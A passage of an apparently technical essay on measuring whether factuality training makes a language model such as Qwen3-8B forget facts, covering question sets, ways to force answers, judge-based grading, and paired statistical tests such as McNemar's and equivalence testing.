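Partial knowledge also affects how much the score moves. If a model forgets an answer but can still rule out two of the four options, its chance of being right falls from 1 to 1/2, so the score drops by less than the formula predicts. If it then loses the partial knowledge too, its chance falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The formula counts that as the loss of a third of an answer, though the model had already forgotten the answer.

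The formula can also put K too low, even below zero. Good exam writers include tempting wrong answers, and a model that picks them will do worse than a blind guesser. I'd report the raw score and treat K as a reminder of how far that score can be from what the model knows.

#### The ceiling for strong models

Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA Diamond could rise or fall substantially, but the strongest models of 2026 have little room to improve. LabIndex lists top scores of 93% to 94% in June 2026 and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. If that is right, a model scoring 94% must be matching the answer key on some invalid questions.

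A ceiling mainly hides gains, since a score near it can still fall. It also makes losses harder to see, because the model's knowledge of a fact it almost always gets right can weaken considerably before its answer changes. A model that reasons well may also work out the right option after forgetting a fact it would once have recalled.

### Other question sets

#### SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues reduced the set to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates; the original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Near-duplicates matter in a retention test because similar questions aren't independent checks of the model's knowledge.

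Haas and colleagues also corrected or removed questions with conflicting sources, and gave many numerical answers an acceptable range. For example, the listed longitude of Lilongwe is 33.7738 degrees, but any answer from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct. They classified only 3.7% of the questions as requiring reasoning, so the set measures recall far more directly than GPQA.

Unfortunately, they also made it harder. When they had to choose among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong, and at the end they dropped questions that all the leading models got right. This leaves more room for future models to improve but removes many of the facts most useful in a retention test. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, scored only 10.2%. An open model the size of Qwen3-8B would probably do no better, so perhaps 100 of the 1,000 questions could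 show a loss.

The set suits stronger models better. Google DeepMind (2025) reported scores of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. At those scores, a model has many known facts it could forget and some room to improve.

Published scores on SimpleQA Verified should be read carefully because many come from free mode. Haas and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of the questions correctly but declined 64.5%, so its forced accuracy could have been anything from 19.2% to 83.7%. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI has told models to guess since 27 August 2026, which cut the average share of declined questions from 15% to under 1%. Its newer scores are therefore close to forced accuracy. Epoch AI also suspects that Qwen3-Max-Instruct had seen the questions in training.

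#### TriviaQA and Natural Questions

TriviaQA (2017) contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions (2019) contains questions that people typed into Google. Haas and colleagues call both sets saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for the results to rank them reliably. Their easiness can be an advantage in a retention test of a small model, which will probably know many of the answers but still miss a fair number.

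Their drawback is that they cover mostly familiar facts. Mallen and colleagues created PopQA partly because popular subjects dominate Natural Questions. A model could forget obscure people and places while remembering famous ones, and its scores on both sets would not change much. Some answers are also out of date, particularly for questions about the latest or current holder of a title. Developers use the large training portions of both sets for fine-tuning, so a tester should check for overlap with particular care.

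FACTS Parametric, the set of recall questions in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), avoids outdated answers by covering only facts that don't change or that the question ties to a date, such as who was US president in 1995. Wikipedia supports every answer. But the developers kept only questions that models found challenging, so the set has the same weakness as SimpleQA Verified when the tested model is small.

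#### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions that an automated system wrote from authoritative sources. They cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering, and have exact names, dates and numbers as answers. The set is a useful complement to PopQA because a model could lose technical facts while keeping those about films and people.

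AA-Omniscience is also difficult. The best accuracy at launch was 39%, and the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 16%. Strong models have since improved quickly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 68%, even though the company removed saturated questions in October 2026. Because the questions change between versions, a tester must use the same version before and after training.

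The standard prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, so the published accuracy is a free-mode score. At launch, GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong, and it declined or only partly answered the other 12%. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and about 31% wrong, and it declined or only partly answered 33%. Claude may well have known more of the answers despite its lower accuracy. A retention test would need a prompt that requires the model to answer every question.

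(The benchmark also defines hallucination rate differently, as the wrong share of the questions that the model did not get fully right. GPT-5's figure of 81% on that measure corresponds to wrong answers on about 49% of all questions.)

Jackson and colleagues made part of the set public. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions and found that their scores, which subtract wrong answers from right ones, differed by only 0.2 points on average. Outside testers can therefore use the public questions with some confidence that they resemble the rest.

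| Question set | Questions | Example of accuracy | Main weakness in a retention test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 14,282 | 20.2% (Qwen3-8B, forced mode) | Many obscure subjects, ambiguous names and guessable relations |
| GPQA, main set | 448 | 48.2% (Qwen3-8B, forced mode) | Mixes recall with reasoning and rewards guessing |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | 72.1% (Gemini 3 Pro) | Too few known facts for a small model |
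| TriviaQA and Natural Questions | Many thousands | Saturated for leading models | Mostly familiar facts, some with outdated answers |
| AA-Omniscience | 6,000 at launch | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1, version 1.1) | Hard for small models, and changes between versions |

### A recommended set

No published question set meets all the requirements for every model, but a tester can select questions to build a set that meets them for the model under test. For a small model, PopQA is a good place to start because it is large. After removing ambiguous subjects, guessable relations and anything that overlaps with the training data, the tester can divide the remaining questions into two sets.

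The *known set* contains questions that the original model answers correctly in repeated sampling. The tester might ask each question ten times in forced mode, with some randomness in the replies, and keep those the model gets right at least seven times. Requiring ten out of ten would limit the set to the model's most secure facts, which are the least likely to show damage. Repeated sampling doesn't remove consistent guesses. A model that answers "red" whenever it is unsure of a colour will do so all ten times, so the tester has to remove relations with easily guessed answers before sampling.

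The *random set* is a random sample of the same pool, so it includes questions that the original model gets wrong. It is less sensitive to losses, but it can also show gains and gives the model's overall accuracy on the pool.

A known set is much more sensitive to forgetting than a random set. If the model forgets a tenth of what it knows, its score might fall from 20% to 18% on a random set, but from 85% to about 76% on a known set.

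#### Regression to the mean

Testing only on a known set can make an unchanged model appear to have forgotten facts. When we select questions because a model did well on them, we include some that it got right by luck, and it will do worse on those next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, a 50% chance on each of another 200, and a 5% chance on each of another 700. If we ask all 1,000 questions once, it gets about 225 right. If we then ask only those 225 again, it gets about 133 right, or 59%. A tester who compared this with the original 100% on those 225 questions would report a large loss of knowledge in a model that hadn't changed.

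Repeated sampling reduces the problem. If we keep only the questions that the model gets right four times out of four, about 78 remain, and it will get about 84% of them right on the next attempt. It will miss the others because it occasionally makes mistakes even on facts it usually recalls correctly.

The remedy is to run the original model on the known set again after choosing the questions, and to use only the new score as the baseline. In the example, the trained model would then show signs of forgetting only if it scored below 84%, rather than 100%.

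A new baseline removes the effect of lucky answers, but the known set still captures losses while missing most gains. Suppose the original model has a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and a 10% chance for each of another 900. Training lowers the chance to 10% for ten questions in the first group and raises it to 90% for ten in the second. On a known set of the first 100 questions, the score falls from 90% to 82%. The score across all 1,000 questions stays at 18%, and a random set would show about the same.

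The model lost ten facts here, so the drop on the known set is real. But the known set doesn't measure the ten facts the model gained, so a tester who used only that set would conclude that the model had less knowledge than before.

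## Making the model answer, and grading what it says

A tester needs an answer to every question from both models, which can be difficult when one of them has just learned to abstain. Stronger methods of preventing abstention tend to change the task more, so it's best to use the mildest one that leaves almost no refusals.

### Six ways to rule out abstention

The mildest way to make a model answer is to leave out the sentence that permits abstention. Park, Cho and Lee (2026) did this in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, with a model that answers questions from retrieved documents. They trained the model with an instruction to answer "unknown" if it couldn't find the answer in the documents. The test prompt omitted that instruction but was otherwise identical, and they report that the model readily switched to answering.

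Leaving out the sentence that permits abstaining changes nothing else about the task, but it may only work if that sentence was the model's cue to abstain. Park and colleagues' model saw the sentence throughout its training, but Qwen3 learned to abstain on ordinary user prompts, few of which would have mentioned abstaining. Leaving the sentence out of a test prompt would therefore probably not stop Qwen3 from refusing.

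Testers usually ask the model for its best guess, as Chen and colleagues did. This signals that an uncertain answer is acceptable, but the word "guess" may also lead the model to reason less before answering, or to name two candidates instead of one. The instruction is a sensible default for the whole question set, provided the tester checks how many questions the model still refuses to answer.

If the model still refuses, the tester can ask again with a firmer instruction, since repeating the same prompt is unlikely to be enough. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that offering "Unknown" as an option suppresses correct answers. They took the questions on which models had chosen "Unknown" and asked each one three more times. The models chose "Unknown" every time on about two thirds of them. With the option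 removed, they got about 66% right. These were true-or-false logic problems, where blind guessing gets 50%. Correcting for guessing suggests that the models could solve about a third of the problems they had declined.

Asking again after a refusal gives the model a second attempt, which a model that answered wrongly doesn't get. The second prompt therefore shouldn't offer hints or extra time to reason. It should also start a new conversation, so that the earlier refusal doesn't lead the model to refuse again. The tester should ask again only when a reply contains no answer, and should apply the same rule to both models.

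A stronger method is to write the start of the reply. Language models continue text, so the tester can begin the reply with "The answer is" and let the model finish the sentence. The model can still refuse ("The answer is unknown to me"), but that is a less natural way to continue. It has no chance to reason first unless the tester inserts the words after the reasoning. The tester must also be able to edit the raw text of the reply, which is easy with an open-weight model but often impossible with a commercial service. The method works well for the few questions the model still refuses to answer after a second request.

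For multiple-choice questions, the tester can make refusal impossible by restricting the output to the option letters. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or small piece of text, and the software can ignore all tokens except A, B, C and D. (Merely asking for a letter is much weaker. A prompt in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) asks for the option letter only, then tells the model to choose "I Don't Know" unless it is certain.)

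Suppose the model would start its reply with "I" (for "I don't know") 90% of the time, with B 5% of the time, and with one of the other letters the rest of the time. If it can only reply with an answer letter, it replies B. We can't tell from that reply whether the model was withholding a fact or just slightly preferred the letter B. Restricting the output from the first token also prevents reasoning, so on GPQA the restriction should apply only to the final answer. The method is a poor fit for PopQA, because the tester would have to invent wrong options, and recognizing an answer in a list is easier than recalling it.

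The strongest method doesn't ask the model to write anything. The tester supplies several candidate answers and calculates how likely the model would be to write each one after the question. If a candidate consists of the tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, its score is

log P(candidate) = log P(t₁ | question) + log P(t₂ | question, t₁) + …

and the candidate with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Every term is zero or negative, so long names tend to score lower than short ones, and common names tend to score higher than rare ones. A tester can divide the score by the number of tokens, or subtract the score that the same candidate gets after a neutral prompt, but the two adjustments may favour different candidates.

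The result also depends on which wrong answers the tester supplies. A model that would never produce "Sarajevo" unaided might still rank it above three implausible cities. Training can also change a model's probabilities more than its answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model only for accuracy often made its confidence signals less informative. Probability scoring is therefore best as a second measure when written answers get worse. Research on unlearning, the deliberate removal of knowledge, uses forced-choice scoring in much the same way.

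### Why the trained model may resist

An instruction to guess will probably work less well after factuality training than before it. Neither the Binary RAR reward nor the TruthRL reward encourages guesses that are unlikely to be correct, and on most of the declined questions the model can make only that kind of guess.

The trained model may keep abstaining even when told to guess. Zhang and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that it is hard to change how often such a model answers just by prompting it. The model may also add doubts to its answers that confuse the grader, or guess carelessly, for example by naming the first plausible city when a little more thought would have produced the right one.

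Park and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of the effect. After the main training, they trained Qwen3-8B for about 100 more steps with a reward only for correct answers. In tests that didn't allow abstention, its average score across seven question sets rose by 0.7 points, and its PopQA score by 0.9. Part of the gain may come from the extra training, and the model had retrieved documents to use, so the gain doesn't measure recall. Still, an effect of one point would matter in a test like the one on Qwen3-8B, where the possible loss on PopQA was only 2.4 points.

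Refusals, hedges and careless guesses tend to lower the trained model's forced-answer score, so they can look like forgetting. A few worked examples in the prompt may help if they show short, definite answers to difficult questions that aren't in the test. The tester should give both models the same examples.

### Scoring the refusals that remain

Suppose we ask each model 1,000 questions in forced mode. The original model gets 400 right and 590 wrong, and refuses to answer 10. The trained model gets 380 right and 560 wrong, and refuses 60. When we ask the refused questions again with a firmer prompt, the original model gets 1 of its 10 right and the trained model gets 9 of its 60.

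| How refusals count | Original model (%) | Trained model (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wrong answers | 40.0 | 38.0 | −2.0 |
| Excluded from the total | 40.4 | 40.4 | 0.0 |
| Asked again | 40.1 | 38.9 | −1.2 |

Depending on how refusals are graded, the same replies could support a claim that the model lost a twentieth of its correct answers or that it lost none. Excluding refusals assumes that the model would have been right on them as often as on the questions it answered. That is far too generous, since models tend to refuse the questions that are hardest for them. Counting refusals as wrong assumes that the model would have answered none of them correctly, which is too harsh but usually closer to the truth.

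Asking again replaces both assumptions with a measurement, so it should provide the main result. Questions the model refuses twice can count as wrong. Testers should also report both models' refusal rates before and after the second request. Without a second request, the trained model's forced accuracy in this example could be anywhere from 38% to 44%, because the 60 refusals, like abstentions in free mode, don't show whether the model knows the answer. If the remaining refusals could change the score by more than the loss the test is meant to detect, testers need a stronger method.

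In their October 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues don't report how many refusals remained in forced mode. If they counted refusals as wrong, the trained model's refusals would have lowered its score, so they can't have hidden a loss. But the original model's refusals would have lowered the baseline and made the trained model look better by comparison. We need both refusal rates to know how close the two scores really were.

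### Matching the conditions

The two runs should differ only in the model.

| What to keep the same | How a difference could look like forgetting |
|---|---|
| System prompt and question prompt | An instruction not to guess in the second run would produce more refusals |
| Worked examples | Without examples of short answers, the model may write replies that are harder to grade |
| Reasoning budget | With less room to reason, the model may run out of tokens before it answers |
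| Decoding, including temperature and number of samples | More randomness makes the model miss facts that it usually recalls |
| Answer format | A switch from options to open questions makes the test harder |
| Grader, including its version and instructions | A stricter grader would reject answers that the first one accepted |

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the question, can make a model abstain more often. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found this effect with a prompt that tells the model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when a question is unanswerable. A similar line in a company's default prompt is easy to overlook and could work against the instruction to guess.

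The same settings can affect the two models differently. For example, if training makes the model's reasoning longer, a limit of 1,000 tokens might cut off 1% of replies before training and 5% after. The tester should raise the limit for both models until it cuts off almost no replies, and report how many are still cut off.

#### Step-by-step reasoning

Whether to let the model reason before answering depends on the questions. Park and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B without giving it documents, both answering directly and reasoning step by step. On PopQA, a judge marked 20.5% of the direct answers and 19.9% of the reasoned answers correct. On Bamboogle, whose questions require the model to combine several facts, reasoning raised the score from 12.8% to 40.8%.

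For single facts like those in PopQA, short, direct answers make sense for the main result, since reasoning adds little and gives the model more opportunity to avoid answering. GPQA requires reasoning, so both models should have the same generous token limit. If resources allow, running each set with and without reasoning would show whether the result depends on this choice.

When a model refuses to answer, its reasoning is worth reading. When Ling and colleagues' models chose "Unknown" on logic problems, an automated classifier found that the reasoning had already reached the correct answer in about 41% of cases. A model may behave differently when recalling facts. An answer that appears only in the reasoning shouldn't count towards the forced score, because the reasoning may mention several candidates.

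#### Several wordings

A single prompt may suit one model better than the other. *Know Or Not* (2025), which tests models on questions about public policy, reports that abstention rates varied significantly with the prompting strategy. A careful tester would write perhaps three versions of the forced prompt in advance, use all of them on both models, and report each result as well as the average. If accuracy falls by half a point with two wordings and by four points with the third, the third may be producing more refusals or answers that are harder to grade.

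Choosing the best prompt wording separately for each model would be a mistake, because the highest of several scores is partly luck and the tester might try harder to find a good prompt for the trained model.

#### The order of the options

On multiple-choice questions, training can change which letter a model picks when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, so it scores about 55%. After training it knows just as much, but it picks C whenever it doesn't know the answer. If C is correct on 30% of those questions, its score rises to 58%.

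To keep a model's preference for one position from skewing its score, the tester asks each question four times, moving every option along one place each time, so that the correct answer appears once in each position. A model that always chooses C when it doesn't know the answer will then be right on exactly a quarter of those attempts. The average over the four orders is the forced accuracy. On GPQA's main set this means collecting 1,792 replies, but they cover only 448 questions, so they don't provide four times as much evidence. If that is too many replies, the tester can shuffle the options once for each question and show both models the same order.

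Ling and colleagues found that moving the "Unknown" option to a different position changed abstention rates by at most 4.1 points. They consider this effect weak, and it is small compared with the rise in abstention they were studying. But if a model's choice among real answers were equally sensitive to position, the effect could easily obscure a change as small as Qwen3-8B's 0.6-point gain on GPQA.

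### Grading the answers

String matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Exact matching accepts a reply only if it is identical to an answer in the key, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. If the key lists "Sarajevo", it accepts "Sarajevo" but rejects "He was born in Sarajevo". The original PopQA grading used a looser version that accepts any reply containing a correct answer, so it would also accept "Belgrade, although some sources say Sarajevo".

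Either version can produce a false result if training makes replies shorter. With exact matching, a model that used to write full sentences and now gives only the name will seem to have learned new facts. With the looser version, a model that used to mention several possible answers and now gives only one will seem to have forgotten some. The second error is plausible for Binary RAR, which more than halved the number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies.

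Scores can depend heavily on the choice of grader. Park and colleagues scored the same systems with exact matching and with a judge, a language model that compares each reply with the answer key. On Natural Questions, a search method called s3 scored lowest of the eleven systems built on Qwen2.5-7B with exact matching (7.3%) and highest with the judge (64.5%). The s3 method doesn't train the model that answers, so that model probably gave good answers that didn't match the key exactly. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-8B answering PopQA questions directly, which scored 15.4% with exact matching and 20.5% with the judge, but it was still about twice the loss that a retention test might need to detect.

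A judge handles different phrasings better and is usually preferable for open questions, but its grades may depend on how confident an answer sounds. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The researchers used GPT-4o to add phrases such as "I'm not sure" without changing the content, and people checked the results. Five language models then graded the plain and hedged versions.

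When judging GPT-4's correct answers, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of them when they were stated plainly but only 73.7% when they were reworded to express doubt. Llama-3-8B dropped from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4-turbo rose slightly, from 86.5% to 88.5%, so testers can't assume that every judge penalizes hedging. Human graders' accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% on plain answers to 87.0% on hedged ones. These judge models are now old, and larger models were generally less sensitive to hedging, so a current judge may do better, but it still needs checking on the answers it will grade.

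We can estimate how much this could distort a forced-answer test. If F is the true forced accuracy, s is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and c is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, then

judged accuracy = F × s + (1 − F) × (1 − c)

When GPT-4o judged GPT-4's plain answers, it marked 92.7% of the correct ones correct (s = 0.927) and 82.1% of the wrong ones wrong (c = 0.821). When the answers were hedged, s fell to 0.737 and c rose to 0.886. If a model's true accuracy is 40%, the judge would mark about 48% of its plain answers correct, but only about 36% of its hedged ones. A model that started hedging all its answers would therefore appear to lose more than 11 points of accuracy without forgetting anything. If it hedged only one answer in five, the apparent loss would be about 2.3 points.

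Grading errors can also make a real loss look smaller. Under the formula, each point of lost accuracy lowers the judged score by s + c − 1 points, or about 0.75 for the plain answers, so a true loss of 4 points would look like 3.

The simplest way to keep most hedges from affecting the grade is to have the model put its answer on a separate line and show the judge only that line, along with the question and the answer key. Telling the judge to ignore expressions of doubt also helps, but in the 2024 tests better prompting only reduced the problem. The tester should also grade both models' answers in the same session, in mixed order, because a commercial judge can change between sessions under the same name.

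#### Checking the judge by hand

People should then grade a sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them or what grade the judge gave. A reasonable sample might contain 200 answers from each model, mixed together, with two people grading each answer and a third settling disagreements. If a reply's style could reveal which model wrote it, the graders should see only the extracted answer. They should still see the full reply for some of the sample, to check that extraction hasn't changed the answer's meaning.

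The values of s and c matter separately for each model, because a judge that is 95% accurate overall can still bias the comparison if it makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's. With good estimates of s and c, the tester could solve the formula for F, but a small sample won't give estimates precise enough to correct a difference of two points. If the sample has 100 correct answers and the judge accepts 93 of them, the true value of s could plausibly be five points higher or lower.

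It is more useful to check by hand every question where the judge graded the two models differently. Those questions account for the whole difference between the scores, and there may be only a few dozen of them. The random sample is still necessary, because the judge may have given two answers the same grade when only one deserved it.

### A pair of prompts and a grading rule

The two prompts below differ in only one sentence. For free mode:

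> Answer the question with a single name, date or short phrase. If you don't know the answer, write "I don't know". Put your final answer on a separate line after "Answer:".

For forced mode:

> Answer the question with a single name, date or short phrase. If you aren't sure, give your best guess, because every question needs an answer. Put your final answer on a separate line after "Answer:".

If the reply contains no answer, the tester starts a new conversation and asks the question again with a firmer prompt:

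> Give the one answer that you think is most likely to be right, however unsure you are. Don't decline. Put your final answer on a separate line after "Answer:".

With an open-weight model, the tester can handle any remaining refusals by starting the model's reply with "The answer is". For multiple-choice questions, all three prompts should ask for an option letter instead of a name, date or phrase.

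Park and colleagues' judge had to answer yes or no to whether an answer was correct, so refusals would be indistinguishable from wrong answers. A forced-answer test needs three grades:

- **Correct:** the answer means the same as one in the key. Ignore differences in spelling, accepted aliases and expressions of doubt.
- **Wrong:** the answer names something else or is too vague, such as "Bosnia" when the question asks for a city.
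- **Refusal:** the reply gives no candidate answer, as with "unknown" or an empty line.

If the model gives alternatives, such as "Sarajevo or Belgrade", only the first should count. If a reply reaches the length limit before giving an answer, the tester should rerun it with a higher limit. The tester should settle the prompts and the grading rule before looking at either model's scores, because it would be easy to become more lenient towards a model that scores worse than expected.

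## Comparing the two models question by question

A forced score gives only the total number of correct answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in forced mode and gets 200 right before training and 200 right after. It may have answered the same 200 correctly each time, or it may have lost many of those answers and gained as many others. To find out, the tester compares the two runs question by question and sorts the questions into four groups.

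| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before training** | Right both times | Lost |
| **Wrong before training** | Gained | Wrong both times |

Forced accuracy changes by (G − L)/N, where G is the number of questions gained, L the number lost and N the total. The score therefore stays the same whenever G and L are equal, however large they are. Both models below score 20% before and after training.

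| | Right both times | Lost | Gained | Wrong both times | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 190 | 10 | 10 | 790 | 5% |
| Model B | 136 | 64 | 64 | 736 | 32% |

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that gains in knowledge shouldn't cancel losses, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They counted gains and losses separately for almost 30 combinations of model and training.

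The last column divides L by the number of questions the model got right before training. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure and notes that the two scores alone are not enough to calculate it. The paper also requires a minimum number of right answers before training. This is sensible because, if a model started with only ten, each lost answer would change the figure by ten percentage points.

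### How many answers change without any training

A model may answer a question correctly before factuality training and incorrectly afterward without having forgotten the fact, because even an unchanged model gives different answers on different runs. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly on each run, it will be right on the first run and wrong on the second 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3).

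Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token, reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain that tiny rounding errors depend on the hardware, the software and which other requests the computer is processing at the same time. They cite work on reasoning models in which accuracy shifted by up to 9% after changes that in theory should have no effect.

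Multiple-choice questions add lucky guesses. By the usual correction for guessing, Qwen3-8B was guessing on about 69% of GPQA questions. If it guessed afresh on each run, a quarter of those guesses would be right the first time and three quarters of these would be wrong the second time. About 13% of all questions would be lost, and another 13% gained, with no change in what the model knew. (The formula that Harmon and colleagues use for chance losses gives only about 9%. It applies the model's average error rate to the lucky guesses, but a question that the model had to guess is more likely than average to go wrong next time.)

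Measuring ordinary variation is better than deriving it. The tester runs the original model twice in forced mode, with the same prompt but different random seeds, and counts the questions lost and gained between the two runs. Suppose the original version of Model B loses 39 answers and gains 39 between runs. Model B lost 64 answers after training, about 25 more than ordinary variation would explain.

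That subtraction gives only a rough estimate, because both counts depend partly on luck. The standard error of their difference is about √(64 + 39), or 10, so the excess could plausibly be anything from 5 to 45. Averaging several repeat runs of the original model would narrow the range somewhat. The excess also tends to understate the real losses. If training makes the model more reliable on questions it used to get right half the time, the trained model will lose fewer of those than the original model did between its own two runs, which offsets real losses on other questions.

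Running the original model with two different wordings of the prompt gives a second baseline, which is usually larger because it includes sensitivity to wording as well as random sampling. It helps show whether training changed the answers more than a harmless rewording would. But if both models see the same prompt, the baseline to subtract is the one from rerunning the original model with a new seed.

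To identify which facts the model lost, the tester can ask each question ten times before training and ten times after, then list the questions that went from at least eight right answers to at most two. If training changed nothing, at most 0.3% of questions would make the list, because even a question with a 50% chance of a right answer has only a 5.5% chance of producing each of those results.

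### The uncertainty of the difference

The net change has its own margin of error. Give each question a value of +1 if the model gained it, −1 if it lost it and 0 otherwise. The average of those values is the change in forced accuracy, d, and its standard error follows from how much they vary:

d = (G − L)/N

standard error = √[(G + L)/N − d²] / √N

The 95% interval is d plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

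Suppose that after training, a model misses 80 questions it used to get right and gets 50 right that it used to miss, out of 1,000, so its score falls from 20% to 17%. The standard error of the change is 1.14 points and the 95% interval runs from −5.2 to −0.8, which is decent evidence of a loss. A tester who had only the two scores would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of questions. That would raise the standard error to 1.74 points and widen the interval to −6.4 to +0.4, so the same loss could be due to chance.

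Matching the questions helps because a hard question is usually hard for both models, and the comparison removes the effect of that shared difficulty. Kübler and colleagues give a typical case in which the model gets about half the questions right and 10% of the questions switch between right and wrong from one model to the other. In that case, ignoring the matching makes the margin of error about 2.2 times too large.

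McNemar's test, introduced in 1947, uses the same counts. It ignores the questions on which the two models agree, since they can't favour either one. If training has no net effect, each remaining question is as likely to be a loss as a gain. In the example, 80 of the 130 changed questions were losses. Under that assumption, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

Kübler and colleagues recommend a one-sided version that tests only for losses, which halves that probability. It gave strong evidence that compression had damaged Llama-3.1 8B, based on a drop of only 0.79 points across several benchmarks.

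The test also works on small samples. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 problems, where one method solves eight that the other misses, and the other solves one that the first misses. The test counts only those nine, and the exact probability is 20/512, or about 4%. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an approximation once there are 25 changed cases, but software can do the exact calculation at any size a retention test is likely to need.

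The interval is more useful than the test for most purposes, because it also gives the size of the loss.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

A non-significant result on McNemar's test doesn't show that the model has kept its facts. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns that such a result is just as compatible with having too little data. Suppose training really lowers forced accuracy by 2.2 points, there are 500 questions, and the answers to 10% of them change between right and wrong. By Kübler and colleagues' formula, a one-sided McNemar's test would detect the loss only about 46% of the time. With 100 questions it would usually miss the loss, so a tester could nearly guarantee a reassuring result by using very few questions.

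An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before running either model, the tester chooses a margin, the largest change too small to matter. The scores count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. If only losses matter, the lower end need only lie above minus the margin, which statisticians call non-inferiority. I'd still report the upper end, because a large gain could mean that the test conditions had changed.

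The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), which *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses to compare translation scores. One test has to reject a loss as large as the margin, and the other has to reject a gain that large. At the usual 5% level, both tests reject when a 90% interval fits inside the margin, so requiring a 95% interval to fit is a little stricter.

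#### Choosing the margin

The right margin depends on the purpose. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, allows a difference of 10 points between the two languages. McNemar's test found differences for four models, but none was above 4.8 points, so the paper treats the versions as practically equivalent. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for matching the difficulty of puzzles, but in a retention test on PopQA, it would let Qwen3-8B lose half its right answers and still pass.

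Setting the allowed drop as a share of the original forced accuracy makes more sense for retention. One twentieth would be 1 point for a model that scores 20%, and about 4 points on a known set where it scores 85%. Someone who needs the model for obscure facts might want a smaller share.

The tester has to fix the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could see that the interval reaches down to −1.8 and then decide that 2 points is a reasonable margin. The ordinary equivalence test doesn't account for a margin chosen this way, but *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) develops methods that do.

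Most published results come without a fixed margin, but readers can still calculate the smallest one the data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports this smallest margin for its own results and leaves readers to decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

#### How many questions to ask

A model that has lost nothing can fail an equivalence test if the test is too small. To give such a model an 80% chance of passing the check for losses with a 95% interval, the tester needs about

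N = 7.85 × s/m²

questions, where s is the share of questions that change sides and m is the margin, both as fractions. (The 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the values for the interval and for the 80% chance.)

| Share of questions that change sides | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,900 | 980 | 440 |
| 10% | 7,800 | 2,000 | 870 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,900 | 1,700 |

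Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. A known set needs far fewer because it is more sensitive to losses. If the original score is 85%, the margin is one twentieth, and only one of the two models answers correctly on 20% of questions, about 870 questions would be enough.

Asking each question several times also reduces uncertainty, but only the part that comes from randomness in the models' answers. Suppose 10% of 500 questions switch between right and wrong from one model to the other, and 8% switch when the original model is run twice. Averaging ten runs of each model would cut the margin of error from about 2.8 points to 1.5. More runs would help little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 500 questions.

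### How much loss the PopQA result allows

Chen and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B's accuracy on PopQA when forced to answer went from 20.2% to 20.6% after Binary RAR training. They don't report a confidence interval, the sample size, or how many questions the model answered correctly only before or only after training.

The PopQA scores appear to come from a sample of 500 questions, each worth 0.2 points. All 24 PopQA figures in the two main tables, half from free mode and half from forced mode, are multiples of 0.2. If the full set of about 14,000 questions had been used, each figure, rounded to one decimal place, would have about a 50% chance of ending in an even digit, and the chance of all 24 doing so would be roughly one in 17 million. The sample size is still an inference, so it is worth checking in the code before relying on it.

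On 500 questions, 20.2% is 101 right answers and 20.6% is 103, so the model gained two more questions than it lost. The standard error also depends on how many questions changed sides. If that was 10%, or 50 questions, the model must have gained 26 and lost 24. The rest is arithmetic:

d = (26 − 24)/500 = 0.004, or 0.4 points

standard error = √(50/500 − 0.004²) / √500 = 0.0141, or 1.41 points

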